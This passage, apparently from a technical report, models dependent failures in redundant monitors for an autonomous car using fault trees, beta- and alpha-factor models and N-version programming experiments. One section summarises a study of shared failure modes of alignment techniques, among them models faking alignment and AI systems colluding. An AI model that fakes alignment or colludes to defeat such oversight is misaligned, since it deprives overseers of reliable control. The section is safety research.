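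| Shared part | What two monitors may have in common | Event to add to the fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The same camera or LiDAR | The sensor delivers no usable data |
| Power | The same supply | The supply fails and both monitors fall silent |
| Clock | The same time signal for matching sensor readings | The clock drifts and both monitors use an outdated position |
| Training data | The same recordings or labelling rules | The demand involves an object that the recordings lack |
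| Base model | The same pretrained network, adapted twice | The demand contains a pattern that this network misreads |
| Specification | The same written definition of an unsafe action | The action is unsafe but the definition permits it |

Unlike a broken sensor, a gap in the training data is always present, so the event's probability is the share of demands that fall into the gap. Suppose all three monitors learned from recordings without overturned lorries and always miss them, and one demand in 500 involves an overturned lorry. The probability of the top event then doubles with the 1-out-of-3 alarm, from 0.00001999 to 0.00003995, but rises by only 7% with the 2-out-of-3 alarm.

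### Adding a LiDAR fault to the diagram

Let L be a LiDAR fault that has probability 0.01 per demand and makes monitors 1 and 2 both miss. The analyst replaces M1 with (M1 OR L) and M2 with (M2 OR L) in the structure function. This adds the minimal cut set {C, L} for the 2-out-of-3 alarm and {C, L, M3} for the 1-out-of-3 alarm.

If the diagram tests L directly after C, either alarm rule needs just one more node. Under the 2-out-of-3 rule, a LiDAR fault leads straight to the end point 1, and otherwise the old diagram applies. The value of the new node is

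0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.028972 = 0.038682.

Under the 1-out-of-3 rule, the fault leads to the node for M3, which has the value 0.1009. The new node therefore has the value 0.01 × 0.1009 + 0.99 × 0.001999 = 0.002988. Multiplying this value by 0.01 for C gives the probability of the top event.

| | 2-out-of-3 alarm | 1-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No LiDAR fault | 0.0002897 | 0.00001999 |
| LiDAR fault in addition to the old miss rates | 0.0003868 | 0.00002988 |
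| LiDAR fault already included in the miss rates of 0.1 | 0.0003551 | 0.00002816 |

The last row applies if engineers measured the miss rates in tests that included LiDAR faults. Adding L to those rates would count the faults twice, so the analyst first has to reduce the rate at which monitors 1 and 2 miss for other reasons to (0.1 − 0.01)/0.99 = 0.0909. The risk still rises, although no monitor misses more often than before.

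L must also be a probability given a demand. Suppose the LiDAR is faulty in 1% of all scenarios, and the controller, which also uses it, proposes an unsafe action in 10% of those. Then 0.1% of all scenarios are demands with a faulty LiDAR, which is a tenth of all demands. Changing L from 0.01 to 0.1 raises the probability of the top event to 0.00126 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm and 0.000119 for the 1-out-of-3 alarm, both more than three times the values in the middle row.

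Some shared causes make a miss more likely but not certain. *Modelling complexity in system safety* handles these by fixing the state of the shared cause, after which the components are independent again. In the earlier fog example, half of the demands occur in fog, and a monitor misses 18% of unsafe actions in fog and 2% in clear weather. If all three monitors behave like this, the probability that they all miss is 0.5 × 0.18³ + 0.5 × 0.02³ = 0.00292, almost three times the 0.1³ = 0.001 calculated from their average miss rate.

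The same method works for two fault trees that share components, such as one for braking and one for steering. For each combination of states of the shared components, the analyst multiplies the two trees' failure probabilities given that combination, then multiplies the result by the probability of the combination. The analyst then adds up these weighted products. *Modelling complexity in system safety* omits the weights from its final formula as printed, so an analyst using it needs to add them.

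### The beta-factor model

A search never finds every shared cause. Reliability engineers account for the rest with models of how often components fail together, whatever the cause. The beta-factor model has one parameter, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. A monitor with miss rate q then misses on its own with probability (1 − β)q, and all monitors miss together with probability βq. In the fault tree, the analyst adds one variable B for the shared cause and replaces each Mi with (Mi OR B).

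With β = 0.1, the car's monitors miss on their own with probability 0.09 and all together with probability 0.01. The probability that they do not trigger the brake is 0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.09² − 2 × 0.09³) = 0.0326 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm, up from 0.028. For the 1-out-of-3 alarm it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³ = 0.0107, up from 0.001. (This usual split makes each monitor's total miss rate 0.0991 rather than 0.1, because both kinds of miss can occur at once.)

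| β | No trigger, 2-out-of-3 alarm | No trigger, 1-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0280 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0284 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 0.0326 | 0.0107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0569 | 0.0501 |
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

The 1-out-of-3 alarm depends far more on β than the 2-out-of-3 alarm does. Even β = 0.01 doubles its failure probability, and at β = 0.5 it is barely better than the 2-out-of-3 alarm. Adding monitors cannot bring the probability below βq. At β = 0.1, a fourth monitor lowers it only from 0.0107 to 0.0101, whereas multiplying the miss rates would predict a tenfold reduction. With the brake included, the top event has probability 0.000336 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm and 0.000117 for the 1-out-of-3 alarm.

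### The alpha-factor and Marshall-Olkin models

The beta-factor model has no place for the LiDAR fault, which disables two monitors and spares the third. The alpha-factor model allows for such causes. Its parameters α1, α2 and α3 are the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one, two or three components. For a group of m similar components with total failure probability q each, the probability of a cause that disables one particular set of k components is

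Qk = k × αk × q / (B × (α1 + 2α2 + … + mαm)),

where B is the number of ways to choose k − 1 components from m − 1.

Suppose engineers examine 1,000 demands and find 275 causes of misses, of which 255 affected one monitor, 15 affected two and 5 affected all three. That makes 255 + 30 + 15 = 300 misses, or 0.1 per monitor per demand. The formula gives a probability of 0.085 for each monitor alone, 0.005 for each pair and 0.005 for all three. The fault tree needs seven variables, and M1 becomes (M1 OR X12 OR X13 OR X123), where X12 is a cause that disables monitors 1 and 2, and so on.

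In these data, 15% of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, so the comparable beta-factor model has β = 0.15.

| Model | No trigger, 2-out-of-3 alarm | No trigger, 1-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.0280 | 0.0010 |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.15 | 0.0351 | 0.0156 |
| Alpha-factor, data above | 0.0399 | 0.0069 |

The beta-factor model overestimates the failure probability of the 1-out-of-3 alarm here and underestimates that of the 2-out-of-3 alarm, because a cause that disables two monitors causes only the 2-out-of-3 alarm to fail.

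High miss rates make it easy to mistake coincidental misses for common-cause failures. Three independent monitors with miss rates of 0.1 will produce an average of 27 double misses and one triple miss by chance in 1,000 demands. An analyst who counts these as common-cause failures gets a failure probability of 0.0458 instead of 0.028 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm, and 0.0039 instead of 0.001 for the 1-out-of-3 alarm. Hardware engineers rarely face this problem, because two independent components that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together only once in a million.

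The Marshall-Olkin model, published in 1967, does not require the components to be similar. Each set of components has its own kind of shock, which arrives at random at a constant rate and disables every component in the set. Two components with individual shock rates a and b and a joint shock rate c both survive until time t with probability e^(−(a + b + c)t). A LiDAR shock with a rate of 0.001 per hour occurs during a ten-hour trip with probability 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 0.00995. The analyst encodes each shock as one variable, as in the alpha-factor model, but gives every set its own probability.

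Three monitors have seven possible shocks, one for each set of monitors that could fail together or alone, and ten monitors have 1,023, so the analyst keeps only the sets that have a plausible cause. In all these models, a shared cause can only make components fail together more often than they would by chance, so the models cannot represent two monitors designed to catch what the other misses.

### Where beta values come from

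Hardware engineers take β values from two main sources. One is operating experience, especially from nuclear power, where analysts read reports of failed pumps, valves and generators and count how many of the failures had a shared cause. The other is a checklist in IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. The engineer scores the design on factors such as physical separation, diversity and protection from the environment, and the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%.

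Neither source supports a value for learned components. The failure reports concern machinery, and the checklist covers only hardware faults. A hardware beta may be reasonable for the computers that run the monitors, but not for monitors that run as designed and still fail to recognize an overturned lorry. Two monitors adapted from the same base network could share a tenth of their misses or nearly all of them. Valiaveedu suggests recording a neural network's failures separately for each range of inputs and expects software tests to supply more data than tests of physical components. He gives a template for such records but no failure data. The α and β in his template describe a probability distribution and are not common-cause factors. Until someone measures how often learned monitors miss the same hazard together, β = 0.1 for them is an assumption, and the analyst should at least repeat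 the calculation with much larger values.

### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Without failure data, an analyst can still ask which conditions would defeat several protections at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) did this for AI alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In their example of redundancy, ten independent techniques each fail with probability 0.1, so the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰. Under the beta-factor model, a β of only 0.1 would raise that probability to about 0.01.

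They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes and judged each combination from the published literature. A failure mode is a condition in which the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The techniques are:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses ratings by another model;
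- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns in a model's internal activity;
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals;
- iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models and train a stronger model on the results.

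| Condition | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
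| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization take little extra work to use with current training methods, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Combining them therefore adds less protection than combining three techniques that fail independently. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. It is still unclear whether this is feasible, because they know of no highly capable general system that uses debate.

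The table is not enough to estimate β, because it does not include the probability of each condition, and two techniques prone to the same condition may still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are unsettled. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. They also exclude monitoring and consider only techniques that shape the model itself. Their method is still useful for monitors, since each row with several entries in a grid of protections and conditions suggests a variable for the fault tree.

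### What a static diagram leaves out

A fault tree with fixed probabilities describes a single moment, so it does not record when components failed, in what order, or how long they stayed failed.

A monitor can crash without anyone noticing. *The Analysis of Fault Trees with Dependent Basic Events* (Andrews, 2024) gives the average probability that such a component is down as λ(θ/2 + τ), where λ is its failure rate, θ the time between inspections and τ the repair time. On average, the fault begins halfway between two inspections, so it lasts θ/2 until the next one and then takes τ to repair. If a monitor crashes once in 10,000 hours of driving, a technician checks it every 500 hours and a restart takes no time, it is down 2.5% of the time. If all three monitors are down this often, in addition to their ordinary misses, the 2-out-of-3 vote fails almost one and a half times as often as it would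 from those misses alone.

Inspecting all monitors on the same day also makes their crashes dependent. All of them work just after an inspection, and each is most likely to be dead just before the next one. The average probability that three monitors are all dead is about (λθ)³/4, which is twice the product of their separate average probabilities. Inspecting them on different days avoids this.

Spare components need a model that tracks the order of failures. Andrews and Tolo distinguish a hot standby, which runs all the time, from a cold standby, which starts only when the main unit fails and cannot fail before then. A warm standby can fail while it waits, but at a lower rate than when it runs. Suppose both units fail at a rate of 0.01 per hour when running, and a mission lasts ten hours. An AND gate with independent failures gives a probability of 0.0091 that both fail, which is correct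 for a hot standby. With a cold standby, the probability is 0.0047, about half as much, because the spare has less time in which it can fail. For components that share a load, the AND gate gives too low a probability, because the failure of one puts more strain on the other.

A fault that persists over successive scenarios concentrates accidents in fewer trips, which a calculation for one scenario at a time does not show. For example, suppose each trip has 100 scenarios, the monitor is the 2-out-of-3 alarm, and the LiDAR is faulty in 1% of scenarios, independently of the controller. If each fault lasts for one scenario, an unsafe action gets through on 3.8% of trips. If each fault lasts for a whole trip and affects one trip in a hundred, the figure is 3.5%, although the average number of unsafe actions that get through is the same. On a trip with a faulty LiDAR, however, the probability is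 63%, so detecting the fault and ending the trip early would prevent much of the harm.

Dynamic fault trees add special gates for spares and sequences. The analyst solves the part below such a gate with a Markov model, which lists the possible states of the components and the rates of moving between them, and treats the result as one basic event. This works well if the dependent components are close together in the tree. If they are far apart, the lowest gate above them all may be the top event, and the Markov model has to cover the whole system. For twenty components with two states each, that model has about a million states.

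Order alone does not always require such a model. *Computing Time-varying Network Reliability using Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakahata, Arizono and Kasahara, 2025) considers networks whose links exist only at known times, such as those between satellites. A message can use a link only if that link exists no earlier than the previous one on its path. The paper encodes this timetable in an ordinary BDD. This works because the order is known in advance and the links still fail independently.

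### Putting joint probabilities on the paths

Dynamic and dependent tree theory, or D2T2, keeps the fault tree and models only the dependent components separately. The analyst sorts these into dependency groups so that components depend only on others in their own group. A small model of each group then gives the probability of every combination of its components' states. If failures and repairs occur at constant rates, a Markov model is enough. Otherwise the analyst uses a Petri net, in which tokens move between places that represent states, after delays drawn from any chosen distribution. A program simulates the net many times and records how long the net spends in each state, so the probabilities have a sampling error.

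In the car, let monitors 1 and 3 run on two computers that share their work. While both run, each fails once in 98 hours on average. If one is down, the other has to do all the work and fails after four hours on average. A repair takes one hour on average and restores whatever is down. In the long run, as many failures as repairs must lead into and out of each state. Solving these equations gives:

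- both computers work: 0.98;
- only the first is down: 0.008;
- only the second is down: 0.008;
- both are down: 0.004.

Each computer is down 1.2% of the time. If they failed independently, both would be down at the same time 0.0144% of the time. Sharing the work makes this 28 times as likely.

A monitor misses every demand while its computer is down and a tenth of demands otherwise. Monitors 1 and 3 therefore both miss a demand with probability 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.016 × 0.1 + 0.004 = 0.0154. The probability that monitor 1 misses and monitor 3 raises an alarm is 0.0954, and the reverse is equally likely. Both raise an alarm with probability 0.7938.

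The usual bottom-up evaluation of the diagram no longer works when the monitors' misses are dependent, because it gives each node a single probability. Under the 2-out-of-3 rule, the car's diagram has one node for M3, which can follow a miss by monitor 1 or a miss by monitor 2. Monitor 3 misses with probability 0.139 in the first case and 0.107 in the second. Tolo and Andrews, in *Fault Tree analysis including component dependencies*, therefore calculate one path at a time. On each path, they multiply the probabilities of the independent events by the joint probability of the dependent ones. If a path includes only some of the events in a dependent group, they sum the joint probabilities over the possible states of the others.

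| Path to failure, given a demand | Independent part | Joint part | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 miss | 0.1 | 0.1108 | 0.01108 |
| M1 misses, M2 alarms, M3 misses | 0.9 | 0.0154 | 0.01386 |
| M1 misses, M2 and M3 alarm, brake fails | 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.0954 | 0.00008586 |
| M1 alarms, M2 and M3 miss | 0.1 | 0.0954 | 0.00954 |
| M1 alarms, M2 misses, M3 alarms, brake fails | 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.7938 | 0.00007938 |
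| M1 and M2 alarm, brake fails | 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.8892 | 0.00080028 |

The products add up to 0.035446, so the top event has probability 0.000354. If the analyst used the same miss rate of 0.1108 for monitors 1 and 3 but treated them as independent, the result would be 0.000329, so the dependence adds 8%. With the 1-out-of-3 alarm, the dependence adds 14%, raising the probability from 0.0000223 to 0.0000254.

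Andrews and Tolo demonstrate the method on the cooling system of a pressure vessel, in which two pumps share a load and two heat exchangers are always replaced together. The example is more useful for learning the procedure than for its figures, because the stated failure and repair rates give a probability of about 0.0002 that both pumps are down, while the table lists 0.0017. They acknowledge that good data are often lacking for single components, and even more so for dependencies.

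The method can also handle dependencies between whole subsystems, such as a complete standby unit with its own sensor, computer and monitor. *Modelling complexity in system safety* describes how to replace each subsystem with one event that has the same failure and repair rates over time. If the subsystem is down with probability Q and fails W times per hour on average, its failure rate is W/(1 − Q) and its repair rate is W/Q. The analyst calculates both rates at several points in time and enters them in a small model of how the subsystems affect each other. This avoids modelling every component of the standby unit in detail.

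Tolo and Andrews (2022), in *An integrated modelling framework for complex systems safety analysis*, stress that the computationally intensive simulation is limited to components for which the usual assumptions fail. D2T2 still takes time proportional to the number of paths to failure, which can be far larger than the number of nodes, whereas an ordinary evaluation takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For example, the diagram for 51 misses out of 101 monitors has 2,601 nodes and about 2 × 10²⁹ paths to failure. Splitting off independent modules first keeps the diagrams small, provided every dependency group stays within one module.

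If too many paths remain, Tolo and Andrews discard those whose probability falls below a threshold. As with discarded cut sets, this makes the result too low, but by at most the number of discarded paths times the threshold. With a threshold of 10⁻¹² and a billion discarded paths, this bound is 0.001, almost three times the car's failure probability of 0.000354.

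## Inputs that are hard for several components at once

Monitors that share no parts can still miss the same demands, because some demands are hard for every monitor of their kind. A list of shared parts would not reveal this dependence. Suppose two companies each build a pedestrian detector with their own cameras, recordings and engineers. Both detectors are more likely to miss a person in dark clothes who steps out from behind a van at night than one who crosses an empty street at noon.

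The theory comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a voter selects the majority output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) calculates how often such programs fail together.

### The variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of all programs that a development process could produce. A proportion θ(x) of these programs fails on input x. For monitors, the population is all the networks that one training procedure could produce from different random starting values and different recordings. The difficulty of demand x is the proportion of these networks that misses it.

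Training two monitors separately is like drawing two members of this population at random. On a particular demand x, the draws are independent, so both monitors miss with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all demands, which E denotes, gives a joint miss rate of E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])²,

joint miss rate = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if almost all demands are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

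A low miss rate does not show that components fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs that failed on 0.02% of inputs on average. Every program was correct on the same 99% of inputs, approximately, and up to a tenth of the programs failed on each of the rest. A majority vote would need 17 such programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the formula that assumes independence gives five.

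The formula gives the joint miss rate averaged over all pairs of monitors the process could produce. Two particular monitors may miss entirely different demands, or exactly the same ones. The formula can therefore help a designer decide whether a second monitor of the same kind is worth training, but it does not give the joint miss rate of the two monitors installed.

### The car with easy and hard demands

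Suppose each of the car's monitors misses 5% of easy demands, which make up 90% of all demands, and 55% of hard demands, which make up the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1. Its variance is 0.0225, so two monitors miss together with probability 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325.

As in the fog example, the monitors miss independently within each class, so the analyst evaluates the same decision diagram once per class and averages the results, weighted by each class's share of demands.

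| Probability given a demand | Easy class (90%) | Hard class (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor misses | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Two particular monitors both miss | 0.0025 | 0.3025 | 0.0325 |
| All three miss | 0.000125 | 0.166375 | 0.01675 |
| Harm with the 2-out-of-3 alarm | 0.008243 | 0.575175 | 0.064936 |
| Harm with the 1-out-of-3 alarm | 0.001125 | 0.167209 | 0.017733 |

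Multiplying by 0.01 for C gives a top event probability of 0.000649 for the 2-out-of-3 alarm, a little over twice the independent result. For the 1-out-of-3 alarm it is 0.000177, nearly nine times the independent result. Adding a variable for the class to the diagram would give the same answer, but the diagram for the 2-out-of-3 alarm would need 11 nodes instead of six. Evaluating each class separately also lets the analyst change the brake's failure probability between classes, for example if the hard demands include icy roads.

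The monitors' misses are dependent because a miss is evidence that the demand is hard. Before any monitor responds, the probability of a hard demand is 10%. After monitor 1 misses, that probability rises to 0.055/0.1 = 55%, so monitor 2 misses with probability 0.325. If both miss, the probability of a hard demand rises to 93%, and monitor 3 misses more than half the time.

Extra monitors therefore help much less than the independence formula predicts. If any monitor can trigger the brake, adding a fourth lowers the probability that all miss from 0.0168 to 0.0092, a factor of 1.8 instead of ten. With majority voting, extra monitors can increase the failure probability. The vote fails on 6.40% of demands with three monitors, 6.04% with five and 6.10% with seven, and the failure rate approaches 10% as more are added. Each monitor misses 55% of the hard demands, so a larger majority vote is more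 likely to miss them. Eckhardt and Lee proved that a majority vote is better on average than a single program if no input has a difficulty above 0.5. If some inputs are harder than that, voting may still help, but there may be a best number of versions.

Using too few classes hides the variation within each class. Suppose the hard class consists of two equal halves, one with a miss rate of 0.15 and the other with 0.95. The average is still 0.55, so tests that record only the two original classes would not reveal the split. The probability that all three monitors miss is then 0.0432 instead of 0.0168, and the top event probability for the 1-out-of-3 alarm rises from 0.000177 to 0.000441. For the 2-out-of-3 alarm it falls from 0.000649 to 0.000601, because the vote now works well on the easier half of the hard demands, while the two-class calculation already had it failing on most of the harder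 half. Merging classes never overstates the risk of a 1-out-of-n alarm whose monitors are all of one kind, but it can overstate or understate the risk of a majority vote.

Very small classes cause the opposite error. If each class contained a single test of a single monitor, every measured miss rate would be 0 or 1. The result would then imply that all monitors miss the same tenth of demands.

### Monitors built by different methods

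Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that teams develop by different methods. A demand then has one difficulty for each method, θA(x) and θB(x). By the same steps as before,

joint miss rate = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two monitors miss together less often than independent monitors would.

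Suppose the car's monitors 1 and 2 use cameras and have the miss rates above. Monitor 3 uses LiDAR, which does not depend on daylight, and misses 1% of the demands that are hard for the cameras and 11% of the others. Its average miss rate is also 0.1. A camera monitor and the LiDAR monitor miss together with probability 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055, about half the 0.01 expected if their misses were independent. The analyst again evaluates the diagram once per class, now using monitor 3's own miss rate for that class.

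| Monitors, each with an average miss rate of 0.1 | Top event, 2-out-of-3 alarm | Top event, 1-out-of-3 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.000290 | 0.0000200 |
| Three camera monitors | 0.000649 | 0.000177 |
| Two camera monitors and one LiDAR monitor | 0.000434 | 0.0000155 |

Replacing one camera monitor cuts the failure probability of the 1-out-of-3 alarm by more than a factor of ten, to slightly below what it would be if the monitors failed independently. The failure probability of the 2-out-of-3 alarm falls by only a third, because that alarm still fails whenever both remaining camera monitors miss.

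*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls a negative covariance unlikely, but states that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. This is because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair is therefore never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, but it can be worse than the better of them. For example, a monitor that misses 40% of demands, whatever their difficulty, is independent of a camera monitor, but the two miss together with probability 0.04, compared with 0.0325 for two camera monitors.

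Littlewood and Miller also found that choosing a program and choosing an input play the same role in the mathematics. If monitors differ in quality, the probability that a randomly chosen monitor misses both of two randomly chosen demands is the square of the monitors' mean miss rate plus the variance of their miss rates.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to examine up to 100 radar echoes, test 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted to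 the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated to equal about twenty years of use. For each input, they compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

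The programs in Knight and Leveson's study contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults they examined. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the faults unique to one program and leaves the shared ones.

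Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work. Part of the disagreement is about what N-version programming includes. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, includes diversity requirements and rules for isolating the teams in the development process. Knight and Leveson isolated their programmers, but gave them all the same specification and language and did not assign them different methods. Their experiment therefore tests Eckhardt and Lee's case more directly than Littlewood and Miller's.

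They wrote that their result might not extend to other applications and that it did not show that N-version programming doesn't work. They did recommend postponing its use in life-critical systems until there was more evidence.

### Programs written by language models

Writing N programs used to cost about N times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes the renewed interest in the method to language models having made programs cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same specification. They combined five coding agents and 23 language models with three programming languages to get 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 admission tests and were then run on the million random inputs.

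Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them, so these programs gave the wrong answer for some radii. Two other conditions were ambiguous in the specification, so a program could be counted as wrong because its programmer had interpreted them differently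 from the reference program.

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing on an input if at least two of its programs failed on it. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed.

The average does not show that voting protected well against a single bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs shared. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. These inputs account for about 157 of an average program's 387 failures, and voting reduced the 157 only to 131. Almost all of the other 230 or so failures occurred on inputs where only one program failed, mainly the worst one, and voting removed nearly all of them. No voting group failed more than 419 times.

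*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, two thirds of them edge cases such as maximum-size inputs.

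A program, or a majority vote of several programs, counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Both gains over a single program were less than half of what they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, one model | Share of the possible gain, different models |
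|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Using different languages helped less than using different models, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Even the most reliable pair of models, at 0.97, was less reliable than the better of the two alone, at 0.98. The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failed tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

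The independence baseline in this study assumes that all tests are equally hard. The shortfall therefore reflects both differences in difficulty between tests and any further similarity between the models, and the figures do not separate the two. The combined effect is the relevant one for a designer who wants to know what a vote will achieve. Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest frontier models, so their percentages may not hold for stronger models.

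### Object detectors and other learned models

Learned models also make correlated errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same data and compared their errors. For house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. For images, errors correlated strongly between similar models, such as two convolutional networks, but only weakly between those networks and the other types. Language models fine-tuned to classify financial news had more widespread correlations, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' similar architecture. They used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate, so the pattern of correlations is more informative than the exact values.

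Nagao and Machida (2026) ran the experiment closest to the case of the car, reported in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in a driving simulator. In one series of tests, up to five different detection models processed the images from the centre camera. In the other, one model processed images from up to five cameras mounted side by side.

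The measure was the share of objects in each image that at least one detector handled correctly, averaged over the images. The objects included any that a detector reported by mistake, which counted as errors by that detector.

| Detectors | Correct in at least one, different models | Correct in at least one, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.867 |
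| 5 | 0.956 | 0.903 |

Two different models were both wrong in 9.6% of cases. If their errors had been independent at the same overall rate, this would have been at most 3.4%. Pairs from the YOLO family, a series of related detectors, reached a share of only 0.84 to 0.85, while FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, reached 0.93. But different designs did not always lead to a higher share, since SSD paired with one of the YOLO models also reached only 0.84.

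These shares are upper limits, because voting does not identify which detector is right. Nagao and Machida also scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality between 0 and 1. The first model alone scored 0.522. Requiring agreement from at least half of the detectors raised the score to 0.609 with four different models, but lowered it to 0.394 with four cameras. The side cameras are in different positions, so their detections often fail to match those of the centre camera. Another of the five models, RetinaNet, scored 0.588 by itself, so choosing a better detector would have given most of the apparent gain from voting.

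### What voting gained without independence

Knight and Leveson's counts can also be used to calculate how often a majority vote among three of their programs would have failed. If k of the 27 programs fail on an input, the vote is counted as failing for every group of three that contains at least two of those k programs, even if their wrong answers differ. Added up over all inputs and averaged over all 2,925 groups, the vote fails 37 times in a million, compared with 702 times for a single program. For alarms, the assumption that wrong answers match is exact, because two alarms that both miss a hazard give the same wrong output.

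| Failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 702 | 37 | About 1 |
| Coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | About 0.3 |

Voting helped in both experiments, although the programs' failures were far from independent. In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, Hatton (1997) argued from Knight and Leveson's data that several average programs may well be better than one good one, and that the advantage is likely to grow as the individual programs improve. Whether it grows depends on which failures the improvement removes. In the car example, one monitor misses 1.56 times as often as a majority of three. If engineers halve the miss rate on easy demands and leave the hard ones as they are, every monitor improves, but the ratio falls to 1.31.

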